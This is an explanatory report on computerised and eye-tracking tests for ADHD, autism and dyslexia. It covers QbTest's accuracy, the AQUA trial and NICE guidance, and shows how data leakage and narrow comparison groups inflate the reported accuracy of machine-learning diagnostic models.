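Shorter and cheaper methods can match this. *Validation of a criterion-based screening and triage pathway for adult ADHD* (Adamou, Fullen and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of a free six-question form for adults in primary care, which had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 87%. An earlier version of the form took less than a minute to complete. Like the computer test, the form is less specific among people with other problems, with a specificity of about 66–71% in three studies cited in the paper.

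### Why the comparison group matters

A test's measured specificity depends on which people without ADHD the researchers recruit. Healthy volunteers have few attention problems and will mostly do well on a dull computer task. Clinicians, however, test people who have come because something is wrong. Those who turn out not to have ADHD may be anxious, depressed, autistic or short of sleep, and any of these can make a person miss targets or respond erratically.

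Adamou and colleagues report that QbTest's specificity in adults ranges from 57% to 85% depending on the comparison group, and falls to 36–41% in some studies that compared ADHD with other psychiatric conditions. At 41%, the test wrongly flags 59 of every 100 people who have another condition. Even if it caught everyone with ADHD, a positive result would raise a 50% chance of ADHD to no more than 63%.

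If a clinic's patients without ADHD include both healthy adults and adults with other psychiatric conditions, the test's specificity there would fall between its values for the two groups. Suppose the test flags 15% of healthy adults and 60% of adults with another psychiatric condition. If 50 people at the clinic do not have ADHD, of whom 40 have another condition and 10 are healthy, about 26 will test positive, which is a specificity of 49%. Researchers who had recruited only healthy volunteers as controls would have reported 85% for the same software and cut-off.

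The evidence in children is similar but less consistent. Ten of the 19 studies in the meta-analysis by Arrondo and colleagues compared separately recruited groups of children with and without ADHD, and eight took their comparison children from the general population. When Arrondo and colleagues kept only studies of clinical or high-risk children, the AUC for overall scores fell from 0.73 to 0.62. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the gap between children with and without ADHD fell from about 0.87 to 0.43 standard deviations. Sensitivity and specificity for overall scores hardly changed in the same analysis, possibly because a partly different set of studies reported them. The study with the lowest risk of bias had AUCs below 0.6 for every score, including 0.49 for presses on the wrong stimulus.

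Autism is particularly hard to compare with ADHD because the two often occur together. *Continuous performance tests in the assessment of children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026) describes two studies that compared them directly. In the first, children with both conditions performed more like children with ADHD alone than like those with autism alone, which suggests that the test picks up something related to ADHD. But intelligence also affected the autistic children's scores, whether or not they had ADHD. In the second study, children with ADHD, with or without autism, made more wrong presses than those with autism alone.

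A positive result is even less likely to be correct when few of the people tested have ADHD. Adamou and colleagues fully assessed 48 adults at an English specialist service, and only six (12.5%) had ADHD. Based on the activity score's accuracy in adult patients, a positive result in that service would raise the chance of ADHD from 12.5% to about 16%.

### The AQUA trial

Clinicians are not supposed to use QbTest alone, so even a moderately accurate test could be useful if it resolved doubts left by interviews and questionnaires. The AQUA trial (Assessing QbTest Utility in ADHD) tested this in ordinary clinics, and Chris Hollis and colleagues published the results in *The impact of a computerised test of attention and activity (QbTest)* (2018).

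The trial included 250 children and adolescents aged 6 to 17, at ten sites, whose doctors or schools had referred them for a first ADHD assessment. All of them had the usual assessment and took QbTest. The researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups. For 123 children, the clinician and the family saw the QbTest report immediately. For the other 127, the researchers withheld it for six months. Because every child took the test, any difference between the groups should come from the report.

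After each appointment, clinicians recorded its length, whether they had reached a diagnosis and, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were. For the reference standard, two experienced clinicians read a structured diagnostic interview that parents and teachers had completed, and agreed on a diagnosis without knowing which group the child was in.

Clinicians reached decisions faster when they had the report. Adamou and colleagues give a hazard ratio of 1.44, meaning that at any point in the six months, children still waiting for a decision got one at a 44% higher rate if their clinician had the report. With the report, appointments were also 15% shorter, and clinicians were more confident and ruled out ADHD in more children.

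*QbTest for ADHD assessment and medication management* (Tomlinson, Owen-Smith and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of appointments at £87.62 per child with the test report and £90.06 without it, a saving of £2.44 before counting the price of the test. The time saved may be more valuable. A diagnosis usually takes about two and a half hours of clinic time, so a 15% saving is about 22 minutes, roughly as long as the test itself. However, an assistant or nurse can supervise the test, so the time saved would be a specialist's.

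The effect on accuracy is harder to judge. Among children who received a decision, clinicians with the report identified 86% of those with ADHD, and clinicians without it identified 96%. Specificity was low and similar in both groups. The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and researchers have said the test speeds up diagnosis without reducing accuracy.

The trial was too small to support that description. The published confidence intervals fit roughly six missed cases among 43 children with ADHD in the report group and two among 52 in the other group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between sensitivities of 86% and 96%, a trial would need about 125 children with ADHD in each group. The result is compatible with the report doing no harm, and also with it causing clinicians to miss ten more of every hundred children with ADHD.

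Correctly ruling out ADHD spares a child an unnecessary diagnosis and possibly medication. But if specificity was the same in both groups and sensitivity was lower with the report, clinicians may have been wrong to rule it out in some of the extra children.

The lower sensitivity may come from missing diagnoses rather than from errors caused by the report. By six months, 80 of the 250 children had dropped out or left the clinic without a decision, and the accuracy figures exclude children without one. More children in the report group received a decision. If the extra ones were difficult cases that clinicians without a report would have left undecided, accuracy in the report group would look worse even if the report had caused no errors. The reference standard was also imperfect, because the two experts had limited information and may have applied the criteria too strictly, which would make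 specificity look lower than it was.

The missing children affect the trial's results on time to diagnosis too. The analysis assumed that those who left would have received decisions at the same rate as those who stayed. That assumption is doubtful, because families may leave a clinic when the assessment is going badly or when the child's problems have eased. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore rated these results as at high risk of bias.

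Five smaller or less controlled studies compared clinics' records before and after they introduced QbTest. Clinicians generally needed fewer consultations afterwards, and in one study the cost of reaching a diagnosis fell from £329.40 to £265.90 per patient. In another, 37% of children assessed without QbTest had ADHD ruled out and were then diagnosed with it within a year, compared with none of those assessed with QbTest. This conflicts with the tentative evidence from AQUA that the QbTest report causes missed cases. But the study involved only 108 children, and other things may have changed at the clinic between the two periods. The largest study, with 549 children before and 549 after, coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic.

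In interviews with staff and families, clinicians valued the test most in difficult cases, such as when parents and school disagreed or a girl's symptoms were subtle. They also found that parents accepted a decision more readily when a computer supported it. One parent was less happy and said that "it felt like the QbTest had said it." Greater confidence and easier acceptance help when the decision is right, but they can make an error harder to correct, especially if clinicians tend to defer to the software (automation bias).

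### What NICE recommends

In diagnostics guidance DG60, published on 21 October 2024, NICE recommends QbTest as an option to help diagnose ADHD in people aged 6 to 17, but only together with a standard clinical assessment by a healthcare professional.

For adults, NICE recommends QbTest only in research. It found no study in which clinicians had combined any of these tests with a normal assessment of adults. It also decided not to apply the children's results to adults, because adults have more possible alternative diagnoses and fewer people who can describe their behaviour. NICE also recommends only research use of QbTest for judging whether treatment is working, and of four other products or their variants for any purpose. These include QbCheck, Qbtech's version for home use, which produces the same scores but tracks movement with a webcam.

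The economic case for QbTest depends on faster decisions. NICE estimates that adding the test costs £6,184 per *quality-adjusted life year*, a year of life in full health, which is below the £20,000 threshold that the analysts used. In the model behind this estimate, by Tomlinson and colleagues, the test adds about £238 per child assessed and gains 0.0385 of a quality-adjusted life year, equivalent to two weeks in full health. The price of the test makes up less than half of the £238. The rest probably reflects the cost of treating more children, because the model assumes that faster decisions let more children with ADHD start treatment.

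The result held under most changes to the model's assumptions, including one in which the test reduced accuracy. But if the share of children diagnosed within six months is closer to the share without the test, QbTest saves money with little or no health gain, and the saving no longer justifies its use. That share comes from AQUA, where many children left without a diagnosis. The estimate of £6,184 is therefore less certain than it looks, even though a large increase in cost would still leave it under the threshold.

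The NICE committee noted that sensitivity in the AQUA trial was lower with the QbTest report, that the trial may have been too small to confirm the difference, and that the accuracy figures covered only children who had received a diagnosis. It concluded that the test's effect on accuracy was uncertain, and accepted the test mainly because it "should only be used to supplement healthcare professional judgement." Hollis, the first author of the trial report, and Samuele Cortese, a senior author of the sceptical meta-analysis by Arrondo and colleagues, were both specialist members of the committee. NICE requires members to declare their interests and excludes those with a conflict.

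NICE also warned against using the test to decide who gets a full assessment (triage). Clinics with waiting lists of several years might be tempted to do this. Suppose 100 children are waiting, half of them have ADHD, and a clinic assesses only those who test positive. Based on the figures from Tomlinson and colleagues, it would turn away about 40 children, 10 or 11 of whom would have ADHD.

At least one English service for young people had already tried something similar, using QbCheck for triage and QbTest an average of 9.8 months later (Manning and Olety, 2021, *Qb technology*). Among the 20 patients studied who took both tests, everyone who scored on QbCheck later received an ADHD diagnosis. But this group would not include children whom QbCheck had screened out, so we cannot tell from the study how many cases the triage missed. The two tests agreed on hyperactivity in only 60% of patients.

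Adamou and colleagues used a better design to evaluate a triage method that does not involve a computer test. Trained physician assistants asked adults waiting for assessment structured questions. A specialist who did not know the result then assessed everyone, including those the assistants would have sent elsewhere. The method identified all six adults with ADHD and would have spared 19 of the 48 a full assessment. With only six cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 61%. Researchers could test QbTest in the same way.

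NICE also found too little evidence to judge whether services should reserve QbTest for people whom a standard assessment has failed to diagnose, which is where clinicians say the test helps most. Tomlinson and colleagues looked for studies of such people and found none.

### What else moves the score

Scores on continuous performance tests vary with a child's condition on the day. Zhou and Zhao cite an experiment in which restricting children's sleep worsened their performance, whether or not they had ADHD. Anxiety can also affect scores. Rewards improve them, so a child who does badly on a dull task may do better when the outcome matters to them.

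Zhou and Zhao use this sensitivity to explain why average differences are reliable but individual results are not. Erratic reaction times are among the best-established group differences in ADHD, supported by a meta-analysis of 319 studies. Some theories hold that people with ADHD have trouble regulating their alertness and effort from moment to moment. If so, a single session measures something that fluctuates, and a difference that appears in the average of many children may be absent in any one child on a given morning. This is only one explanation, but it fits the modest reliability of such tasks on retesting.

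Children with lower intellectual ability tend to respond more slowly and less consistently and to miss more targets, which can look like ADHD. Bright children with ADHD may score in the normal range despite serious difficulties in class. Comparing a child with others of the same age and sex does not correct for these effects of intelligence. NICE cautions that the tests may not suit people with learning disabilities, visual impairments or physical disabilities. AQUA excluded children with severe learning disabilities, so its results do not apply to them.

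Stimulant medicines such as methylphenidate reduce missed targets and wrong presses, so a child tested while on medication may appear not to have ADHD. AQUA avoided this problem by excluding children already taking ADHD medicine.

The same effect makes the test attractive for checking whether a medicine works. *Using QbTest for monitoring pharmacological treatment response in ADHD*, a commentary, notes that the American regulator allows this use in children and adults. The evidence for it is thin. Tomlinson and colleagues found one accuracy study, and its reference standard for a good outcome included QbTest, so some agreement was inevitable. A feasibility trial of 44 children was too small to measure benefit. Zhou and Zhao add that a real improvement on the test does not show that the child is coping better at school or at home, which a clinician would need to check separately.

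Unlike pupil size, the scores are easy to distort on purpose, because anyone can miss targets, press at random and fidget. A person who wants a diagnosis, perhaps to get medication or extra time in exams, can produce an abnormal Q-score without special knowledge, and comparing it with the normal sample does not show whether they could not do better or chose not to. It is harder to score well above one's real ability, so a normal result is less likely to be faked than an abnormal one.

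Zhou and Zhao advise clinicians to check a child's cooperation, understanding of the instructions, sleep and medication, and any validity indicators the test provides, before interpreting a score. These indicators are unlikely to catch everyone who is faking. Adamou and colleagues cite research on an ADHD questionnaire, a different kind of test, in which a combination of built-in checks caught only 41–51% of people who were faking.

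The equipment can also affect the results, because the activity score includes movement caused by an itchy headband. Staff told researchers that some children, particularly autistic children, found the tight headband uncomfortable, and that others became anxious at the word "test".

### Adding machine learning

QbTest does not need a model trained on diagnosed patients. Newer systems add such models, often together with eye tracking or a virtual classroom where a teacher talks and other pupils cause distractions. These systems are meant to find patterns that three summary scores do not capture, such as where a child looks just before missing a target.

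Zhou and Zhao reviewed this work up to June 2026. Machine-learning models that use test scores or gaze have separated people with and without ADHD well in individual studies. In adults, adding gaze measures to a test with built-in distractions improved classification, much as gaze improved sensitivity in the children's study that Nurhasan and Kasprowski describe. But most developers used existing data and tested their models on people from the same dataset. No study has yet shown that systems combining such tests with gaze or machine learning add information beyond a standard clinical assessment. Zhou and Zhao class these systems as research tools and consider the evidence for QbTest and the older tests more mature.

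QbTest adds information if including it makes diagnosis more accurate than the clinician's other measures do alone. Adamou and colleagues cite research in which adding QbTest to rating scales raised accuracy from 81% to 90% in distinguishing adult ADHD from autism. This is the right comparison because it starts with what the clinician already has and uses a difficult alternative diagnosis. Tomlinson and colleagues describe a study in older adults that started with QbTest instead. A model based on QbTest alone caught 56% of cases, and adding a clinical measure of symptoms raised this to 91%. The increase shows the value of the clinical measure, but cannot show whether QbTest contributed anything to the combination.

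The comparison group matters for these models too. If developers train a model only on children with ADHD and healthy volunteers, extra signals may help it separate those two groups better without helping it tell ADHD from anxiety. Zhou and Zhao found much less research comparing ADHD with other conditions than comparing it with typical development.

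## Why does accuracy fall when the software meets new people?

Developers have tested most machine-learning models for attention tests only on people from the same dataset that supplied the training data. Many gaze and brain-wave models have had an even easier test, because recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data. When researchers test such models on people who were not in the training data, accuracy can fall by 20 to 35 percentage points.

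### One dataset, four teams

The drop is easiest to see in a public dataset from the University of Picardy in France. For *Computer-Aided Screening of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2021), Cilia, Carette and colleagues recorded the gaze of 59 children, 29 of them autistic, as they watched photographs and videos for about ten minutes. The children were about 8 years old on average. The team turned each stretch of recording into a *scanpath* image, which shows the path of the gaze across the screen and uses colour to show how fast the eye moved. This produced 547 images, about nine per child.

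Other teams have since reused these children's data. *Investigation of Eye-Tracking Scan Path as a Biomarker for Autism Screening* (Kanhirakadavath and Chandran, 2022) used the same images, and *Diagnosing autism spectrum disorder based on eye tracking technology* (Al-Adhaileh, Alsubari and colleagues, 2025) used the raw gaze measurements. The newest model is in *Participant-Independent Classification of Autism-Related Visual Attention Patterns from Eye-Tracking Scanpath Images* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026).

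| Team | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cilia and colleagues | Images picked at random | 90% accuracy |
| Cilia and colleagues | Images of children left out of training | 71% accuracy |
| Kanhirakadavath and Chandran | Images picked at random | AUC 0.78 |
| Kanhirakadavath and Chandran | Images picked at random, after adding rotated copies | AUC 0.97 |
| Kanhirakadavath and Chandran | One image per child | 73% accuracy |
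| Al-Adhaileh and colleagues | Single gaze measurements picked at random | 99.8% accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Images of children left out of training | 87% accuracy |

Even 71% accuracy is only 11 percentage points better than calling every image "not autistic". That would be right 60% of the time, because 328 of the 547 images come from children without autism.

### Two kinds of leakage

*Data leakage* means that information from the test data reaches the model during training. In this dataset it happens in two ways.

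One reason is that recordings of the same person can appear in both the training and test data. Suppose researchers divide the images at random into three parts, train on two and test on the third. If a child has nine images, the chance that a given test image has no other image of that child in the training data is about 1 in 6,500. Eye movements differ enough between people that engineers have tried using them for identification, and a slightly poor calibration can distort all of a child's images in a distinctive way. A model can therefore match a test image to the child's other images and repeat their label. A model that had learned nothing about autism but could match 80% of test images this way would get those right and guess half of the rest correctly, reaching 90% accuracy.

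The other kind of leakage comes from copied images. Neural networks need many examples, so developers often enlarge a small dataset with altered copies, a step called augmentation. Kanhirakadavath and Chandran rotated every image by 45, 60, 90 and 180 degrees, bringing the total to 2,566, before dividing the images into training and test data. A test image could therefore have a rotated copy in the training data. The AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.97 with augmentation. Cilia and colleagues also made five altered copies of each image, so both kinds of leakage may have contributed to their 90%.

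Splitting the data by child keeps images of the same child, including copies, from ending up in both the training and test sets. Researchers assign each child to one set before they do anything else, and make copies only of the training images.

Kanhirakadavath and Chandran acknowledged "possible data contamination" and ran a further test with one image per child. The model correctly classified 26 of the 30 children without autism but only 17 of the 29 with it. This test may also be flawed, because the researchers had adjusted the model's design on the full set of images until it scored well. It is also unclear where five of the 59 children came from, since Zhang and colleagues report that only 54 have any published images. In their abstract, Kanhirakadavath and Chandran still give the 97% first and count the 547 images as 547 children.

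The 99.8% accuracy has at least two problems. Al-Adhaileh and colleagues randomly split individual rows of gaze data between the training and test sets, so the row recorded a fraction of a second before a test row was probably in the training data. They also gave the model each child's score on the Childhood Autism Rating Scale, which rates the severity of autism. Every child without autism in this dataset has the lowest possible score, 15, while the autistic children average about 33, so the score alone is nearly enough to determine the diagnosis.

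The analysis also used only 1,048,575 of the roughly 2.17 million rows in the recordings. That is exactly how many rows fit in an Excel worksheet below a header, so the researchers probably lost the rest by opening the file in a spreadsheet. It is unclear how many of the 59 children remained in the data.

### A model that split by child

Zhang and colleagues divided the 54 children with images into five groups, keeping each child's images in the same group. They trained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, rotating until they had tested every child, then repeated the procedure with a new division. For each child, they averaged the model's estimated probability of autism over all the images and both rounds, and classified the child as autistic if the average was above 0.5, a cut-off they had fixed in advance. The model correctly classified 22 of the 26 autistic children and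 25 of the 28 others, or 47 of 54 (87.0%).

Part of the improvement from 71% to 87% comes from measuring accuracy per child instead of per image. The earlier model classified 71% of single images correctly, while the new model classified 87% of children correctly, and averaging about ten images per child cancels some of the noise. Standard image-recognition networks, tested on the same children in the same way, classified 41 to 45 of the 54 correctly. None of them differed significantly from the new model, so the new design may have contributed little.

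The study included only 54 children, so the researchers' 95% interval for accuracy is wide, from about 78% to 94%. At the bottom of that range the model would misclassify more than one child in five, and at the top about one in eighteen. Some individual results were also unstable. One autistic child's estimated probability changed by at least 0.4 between the two rounds, although only the children used for training had changed.

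The 87% excludes the five children without images, three of whom were autistic. If a clinic treated a failed recording as a failed test, the figure would be 47 of 59, or 80%.

Splitting the data by child shows how the model might do on another child recorded in the same laboratory, with the same tracker and videos. Zhang and colleagues say they did not test it on other centres, trackers, age groups or populations.

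### The same problem in brain-wave models

Brain-wave studies are especially prone to leakage because researchers cut each recording into many short windows. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) measured the effect using recordings from 121 children, 61 of them with ADHD, cut into about 15,000 two-second windows, each overlapping the next by a second. When windows were divided at random between training and testing, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 95.6%. The same kind of model with the same settings reached only 61.0% when it was tested on children left out of training, where guessing gives 50%.

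The result was almost identical in a second dataset of 149 adults, 100 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Balanced accuracy fell from 92.0% to 56.2%. The two datasets differ in age, diagnosis, task and equipment, so the inflated accuracy is unlikely to be specific to one of them.

*Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, 2026) compared several models on the same 121 children. When segments were divided at random between training and testing, the most accurate model, at 90.0%, used the power of the brain waves in different frequency bands, including theta and beta. When children were held out for testing, its accuracy fell to 65.6%, and a neural network that worked on the raw signal became the most accurate, at 72.7%. That network had scored only 75.2% in the random test. Leakage can therefore lead developers to pick the wrong model as well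 as to overstate its accuracy. The neural network still wrongly classified 47% of the segments from children without ADHD.

Studies often train and test software on data from the same people. According to *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, only 17 of 63 studies that used neural networks to identify a disorder from brain waves clearly avoided this.

Some models still do well on people whose data was kept out of training. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG* reports a balanced accuracy of 93.5% for depression in this kind of test. The same identification numbers also appeared in the folders for different diagnoses, a less obvious problem that the researchers had to fix. The result comes from one dataset, so it still needs testing on others.

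### New videos, new trackers

Accuracy can fall for reasons that splitting the data by person doesn't fix. A Brazilian team tested this with its earlier gaze model for autism. The model uses two sets of maps, one showing where autistic children tend to look in each part of a video and the other showing where typically developing children look. It compares a new child's gaze with both, and each part of the video counts as one vote.

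An eye-tracking model for diagnosing autism had an AUC of 0.82 in the original study of 106 participants. *Computer-aided autism diagnosis using visual attention models and eye-tracking* (Franco, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) reports that the trained model had an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, on 77 new children watching a new video. Retraining the model on the new recordings raised the AUC to 0.71.

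The researchers conclude that the model needs retraining for every new video. This is plausible because, although both videos showed social scenes beside geometric patterns, the new one had fewer people, brighter patterns and less movement. But the tracker was also different, and the autistic children were about two years younger, so the study can't show how much each change mattered. Leakage may also have contributed. As the paper describes the method, the researchers divided the video frames, not the children, between training and test. A child's own gaze would then have helped to build the maps that later classified that child, which could have inflated both the 0.82 and the 0.71.

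If a clinic replaces the video or the tracker, the model's earlier validation may no longer apply. Retraining the model isn't a simple fix, because it requires recordings from children whose diagnosis is already known.

### Choices that use the test data

Developers make many decisions besides training the model, and any decision they make after seeing the test results can inflate the measured accuracy. EarliPoint's cut-off, for example, was the one that worked best for the discovery group, and specificity fell by almost eight points in new children (section 4).

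Franco and colleagues show how much a single setting can affect accuracy. Their software merges neighbouring video frames until the movement between them reaches a threshold. With the earlier study's threshold of 0.33, a newer version of the model had an AUC of 0.74 on the 77 children. The researchers then tried nine thresholds on the same children, and the best, 0.08, gave an AUC of 0.96. The AUC was erratic for thresholds below 0.2, which suggests that the 0.96 is partly due to chance. To find out how much, they would have to test the 0.08 threshold on other children.

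Choosing which measurements to use can have the same effect. In *Depression Recognition Using Machine Learning Algorithms With Eye Tracking*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) took 43 measurements of eye movements and brain responses from each of 138 Chinese medical students. They kept the measurements that differed significantly between the depressed group and the others, and only then divided the students into training and test groups. Data from the students in each test group had therefore already influenced the choice of measurements. Even if none of the 43 were related to depression, about two would have passed by chance, and those two would have appeared to work in the test. Chen and Huang's study of depression avoided this by selecting measures using only the training data (section 3).

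### What the label means and who is in the comparison group

The quality of a model's training labels limits how good the model can be, and researchers often use a convenient substitute for a diagnosis. In the study of medical students, "depression" meant a score above 5 on the PHQ-9, a nine-question form with a maximum of 27. Clinicians usually look further at scores of 10 or more. Liu and colleagues also excluded anyone with a history of mental disorder, so, taken literally, their depressed group contained nobody with a diagnosis of depression. A model trained on these labels predicts the result of the form, and it may do much worse at identifying patients whom a psychiatrist would call depressed.

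The comparison group creates a similar problem. All the models for the French dataset separate autistic children from typically developing ones, so nobody knows how they would classify a child with a language delay or ADHD. QbTest's specificity fell to 36–41% in some comparisons with other psychiatric conditions, and leaving out children with uncertain diagnoses raised EarliPoint's figures. The groups may also differ in other ways. In Franco and colleagues' study, the autistic children had an average IQ of 91 and the others 105, so a model might partly detect differences in IQ.

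### How often do researchers test models elsewhere?

*External validation* means testing a finished model on people, sites or equipment that played no part in building it. Reviews of eye tracking find it is rare. Tecar, Chiperi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-Tracking as a Screening Tool in the Early Diagnosis of Autism*, included 57 studies of children up to 3 years old and classed only nine as studies of diagnostic accuracy. The machine-learning studies among the 57 often trained their models on fewer than 50 to 100 people. Few used separate test groups or outside data, and most reported little about how they prevented leakage. The review's abstract nevertheless highlights their best results, a sensitivity of up to 89% and a specificity of up to 86%.

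A 2026 meta-analysis combined 25 studies of such models in autistic children and adolescents, with more than 2,300 participants in total, about 90 per study. According to EMJ's *AI Uses Eye-Tracking Technology to Diagnose Autism*, the pooled accuracy was 85%, and the researchers named small samples and a lack of external validation among the main limitations. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but if many of the studies had leakage, the pooled accuracy is inflated too.

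Inflated figures also spread through reviews that repeat them. *AI-assisted early screening, diagnosis, and intervention for autism in young children*, a 2025 review, gives a range of 80.5% to 98.33% for models that combine eye tracking with neural networks. The top figure matches one that Al-Adhaileh and colleagues list for an earlier model built on the same French children's data. A clinician who reads only the review won't learn that accuracy on that group's images fell to 71% when the data were split by child.

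External validation is also lacking in other areas. Nurhasan and Kasprowski call for it in their review of eye-movement models for a range of brain disorders. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a 2026 review, found that only 20 of 264 studies (7.6%) had tested their model on an outside group. The reviewers judged none of the 264 to be at low risk of bias, partly because their rules counted a missing outside test as a weakness.

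### Who is missing from the data?

A model's overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups, and most studies are too small to reveal them. The problem is clearest for girls. According to *The Diagnostic Potential of Eye Tracking to Detect Autism Spectrum Disorder*, several studies included at least five autistic boys for every autistic girl. Franco and colleagues had only four girls among their 33 new autistic children. Even if a model identified all four, its true sensitivity in girls could be as low as 40%. Researchers would need about 50 autistic girls to measure a sensitivity of around 85% to within ten points.

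Having a different ratio of boys to girls in each group can also distort a model's results. Published descriptions of the French dataset disagree on how many girls were in each group. Cilia and colleagues list 10 among the autistic children and 11 among the others, while Al-Adhaileh and colleagues list 4 and 17. If the second version is right, a program that called every boy autistic and every girl not autistic would be correct for 42 of the 59 children, or 71%, the same accuracy as in the test split by child. This match doesn't prove that the model detected sex, which would require boys and girls to look at the screen differently, but anyone using the data should settle which version is correct.

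There is even less evidence on ethnicity and eye colour. An infrared tracker finds the pupil by its contrast with the iris. How much infrared light the iris reflects depends partly on its colour, so tracking quality could vary between people. None of the autism models in this section has separate results by ethnicity or eye colour. Glasses make a measurable difference, at least with webcams, as the test of Chiasm showed (section 2).

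Language can matter even though the software never analyses what the child says. In the French videos, a woman greets the child and talks about objects, and all the children were native French speakers. A child who doesn't understand the words may look elsewhere, and the model could not distinguish that from autism.

Another gap is data on co-occurring conditions. Many autistic people also have ADHD, but Franco and colleagues had no information about which of their participants had other conditions. Without that information, nobody can check whether a model works for an autistic child who is also restless or anxious. The researchers suggest that future studies control for co-occurring conditions.

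Some children are left out of the results. Franco and colleagues excluded anyone whose calibration failed twice or whose recording had lost 20% of its data. This improves data quality, but it probably removes the children who find it hardest to sit still and look at a screen. If a model identifies 85% of the autistic children who complete a recording, but one autistic child in five can't complete one, it identifies 68 of every 100 autistic children.

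Some models may treat a poor recording as a sign of autism. One of the inputs that Al-Adhaileh and colleagues selected was the tracking ratio, the share of time the tracker could detect the eyes. If autistic children in the training data moved more and so had lower ratios, a child without autism whose glasses interfere with tracking could be scored as more likely to have autism. Researchers could check for this by testing how well the tracking ratio alone predicts the diagnosis.

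## What can teachers learn from software that reads pupils' eyes and faces?

A model trained on only a few dozen children in a laboratory would be used on far more new children in schools. Companies and researchers propose three uses for such software in schools: finding pupils who struggle to read, estimating how much attention or effort a pupil is giving, and inferring how a pupil feels. The evidence is best for reading, partly because researchers can check the software against an ordinary reading test. They have no equally good check for attention or feelings.

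### How a dyslexia screener uses eye movements

Dyslexia is a persistent difficulty in reading words accurately and fluently. Estimates of how many people have it range from 5% to 12%, because reading ability varies continuously and someone has to choose a cut-off. Nilsson Benfatto, Öqvist Seimyr and colleagues explain in *Screening for Dyslexia Using Eye Tracking during Reading* (2016) that it is a problem with language, not with the eyes. But readers look longer at words they take longer to work out, so eye movements reveal the difficulty indirectly.

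When skilled adults read, their fixations last about 250 milliseconds on average, and 15–20% of their saccades are *regressions*, which go back to earlier text (Strandberg, Nilsson and colleagues, 2022, *Eye Movements during Reading and their Relationship to Reading Assessment Outcomes*). Children with reading difficulties make more and longer fixations and shorter forward saccades, and many studies also find more regressions. These differences slow reading, so reading speed reflects much of the pattern.

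The simplest screeners average these measures over a passage and combine them. *RADAR* (2016) describes one that produces a total reading score. The screener correctly classified 30 of 32 children with dyslexia and 35 of 37 others, and the researchers judged each child using a score built from the other children's data. Because the study included only 32 children with dyslexia, the true share of such children that the screener detects could be as low as 79%.

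Averaging eye-movement measurements discards the order in which the movements happened. Huber, Reich and Jäger (2026), in *Fixation Sequences as Time Series*, keep that order by plotting how far across the screen a person is looking at each moment. In their example, the gaze moves right to 570 pixels and then jumps back to 282, leaving a dip in the graph that the software records as 288 pixels deep. Small dips, which may be noise, count for less because their depths are small. Adding these measurements to the usual averages improved the detection of dyslexia in recordings of people reading Danish.

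Similar eye movements can have several causes, and no refinement of this kind can change that. Strandberg and colleagues note that children with reading difficulties move their eyes like younger children who read at the same level. A pupil who has had little practice, or who is still learning the language of the school, may therefore produce a similar recording to a pupil with dyslexia.

### What the models learned to predict

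Many dyslexia models are built on one set of Swedish recordings. In 1989 researchers identified 103 high-risk pupils among 2,165 second-graders. These pupils scored in the bottom 5% on two tests of word reading, and their teachers independently reported persistent problems. The researchers matched most of them with pupils of the same sex, class and nonverbal ability whose word reading was average or better. A year later the children wore eye-tracking goggles while silently reading ten short sentences.

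Nilsson Benfatto and colleagues returned to the 185 surviving recordings more than two decades later. They calculated 168 features for each child and tested the classifier only on children left out of training. They also selected features using only the training data, which avoids one of the leaks described in section 6. The classifier needed less than a minute of reading and was right for 95.6% of the children, with sensitivity and specificity both close to 96%. A version using 126 randomly chosen features did almost as well (95.3%), so many of the features probably carry the same information about how hard the child found the text.

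The study's weakness is that it left out most of the pupils a teacher is unsure about. It compared the weakest 5% of readers with average and good readers, and included almost no one in between. Suppose the software flagged 20% of these in-between pupils, and flagged the others at the published rates. In a school of 1,000, it would flag 48 of the 50 weakest readers, 22 of the 500 average or better readers, and 90 of the 450 in between. Only 30% of the flagged pupils would be the weakest readers the software was built to find, though some of the others might also benefit from help.

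The children's labels came from reading tests and teachers, and nobody knows how many of the high-risk pupils ever received a diagnosis of dyslexia. Dutta, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) call such substitutes for a diagnosis *proxy labels* in *AI-enabled eye-movement and emerging multimodal frameworks for precision dyslexia screening*. Their review covers 23 studies, 14 of which built predictive models. One of the 14 only distinguished types of eye movement, and the table shows which labels the other 13 used.

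| Recordings | People | What the label meant | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish children (four papers) | 185 | Low scores on reading tests, plus teacher's judgement | 95.6–96.6% accuracy |
| Finnish students | 161 | Score below a cut-off on a reading-fluency test | 89.7% accuracy |
| Russian pupils | 307 | Dyslexia, or a broader group at risk | AUC 0.98–0.99 |
| Readers aged 11 to 54 | 97 | Diagnosis | 80.2% accuracy |
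| Portuguese children | 59 | Diagnosis of dyslexia or ADHD | 81.4% accuracy |
| Turkish children, electrodes near the eyes | 36 | Diagnosis | 99.97% accuracy |
| Czech pupils | 35 | Diagnosis | 86.7% accuracy |
| Serbian children (two papers) | 30 | Diagnosis | 88.9–94% accuracy |
| Taiwanese pilot in virtual reality | 14 | Diagnosis | About 98% accuracy |

Four of the five papers that relied entirely on proxy labels used the same 185 children, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Among the papers that used diagnoses, the two highest figures come from studies of 14 and 36 people. A model cannot be right about 99.97% of 36 people, so that figure must have been calculated from pieces of recordings, and leakage may have inflated it (section 6). The figures of 80.2% and 88.9–94% come from studies that did not split any person's data between training and testing. The Czech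 model also reached 86.1% on a second dataset, while few of the other models were tested on one.

Proxy labels have some value. Low word-reading scores are central to what clinicians mean by dyslexia, and studies that followed the Swedish children to age 29 found that most of the high-risk group continued to have reading problems. But a model trained on these labels predicts the result of a reading test, so it is unclear why a school would use the model instead of simply giving the test.

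### The products that schools use

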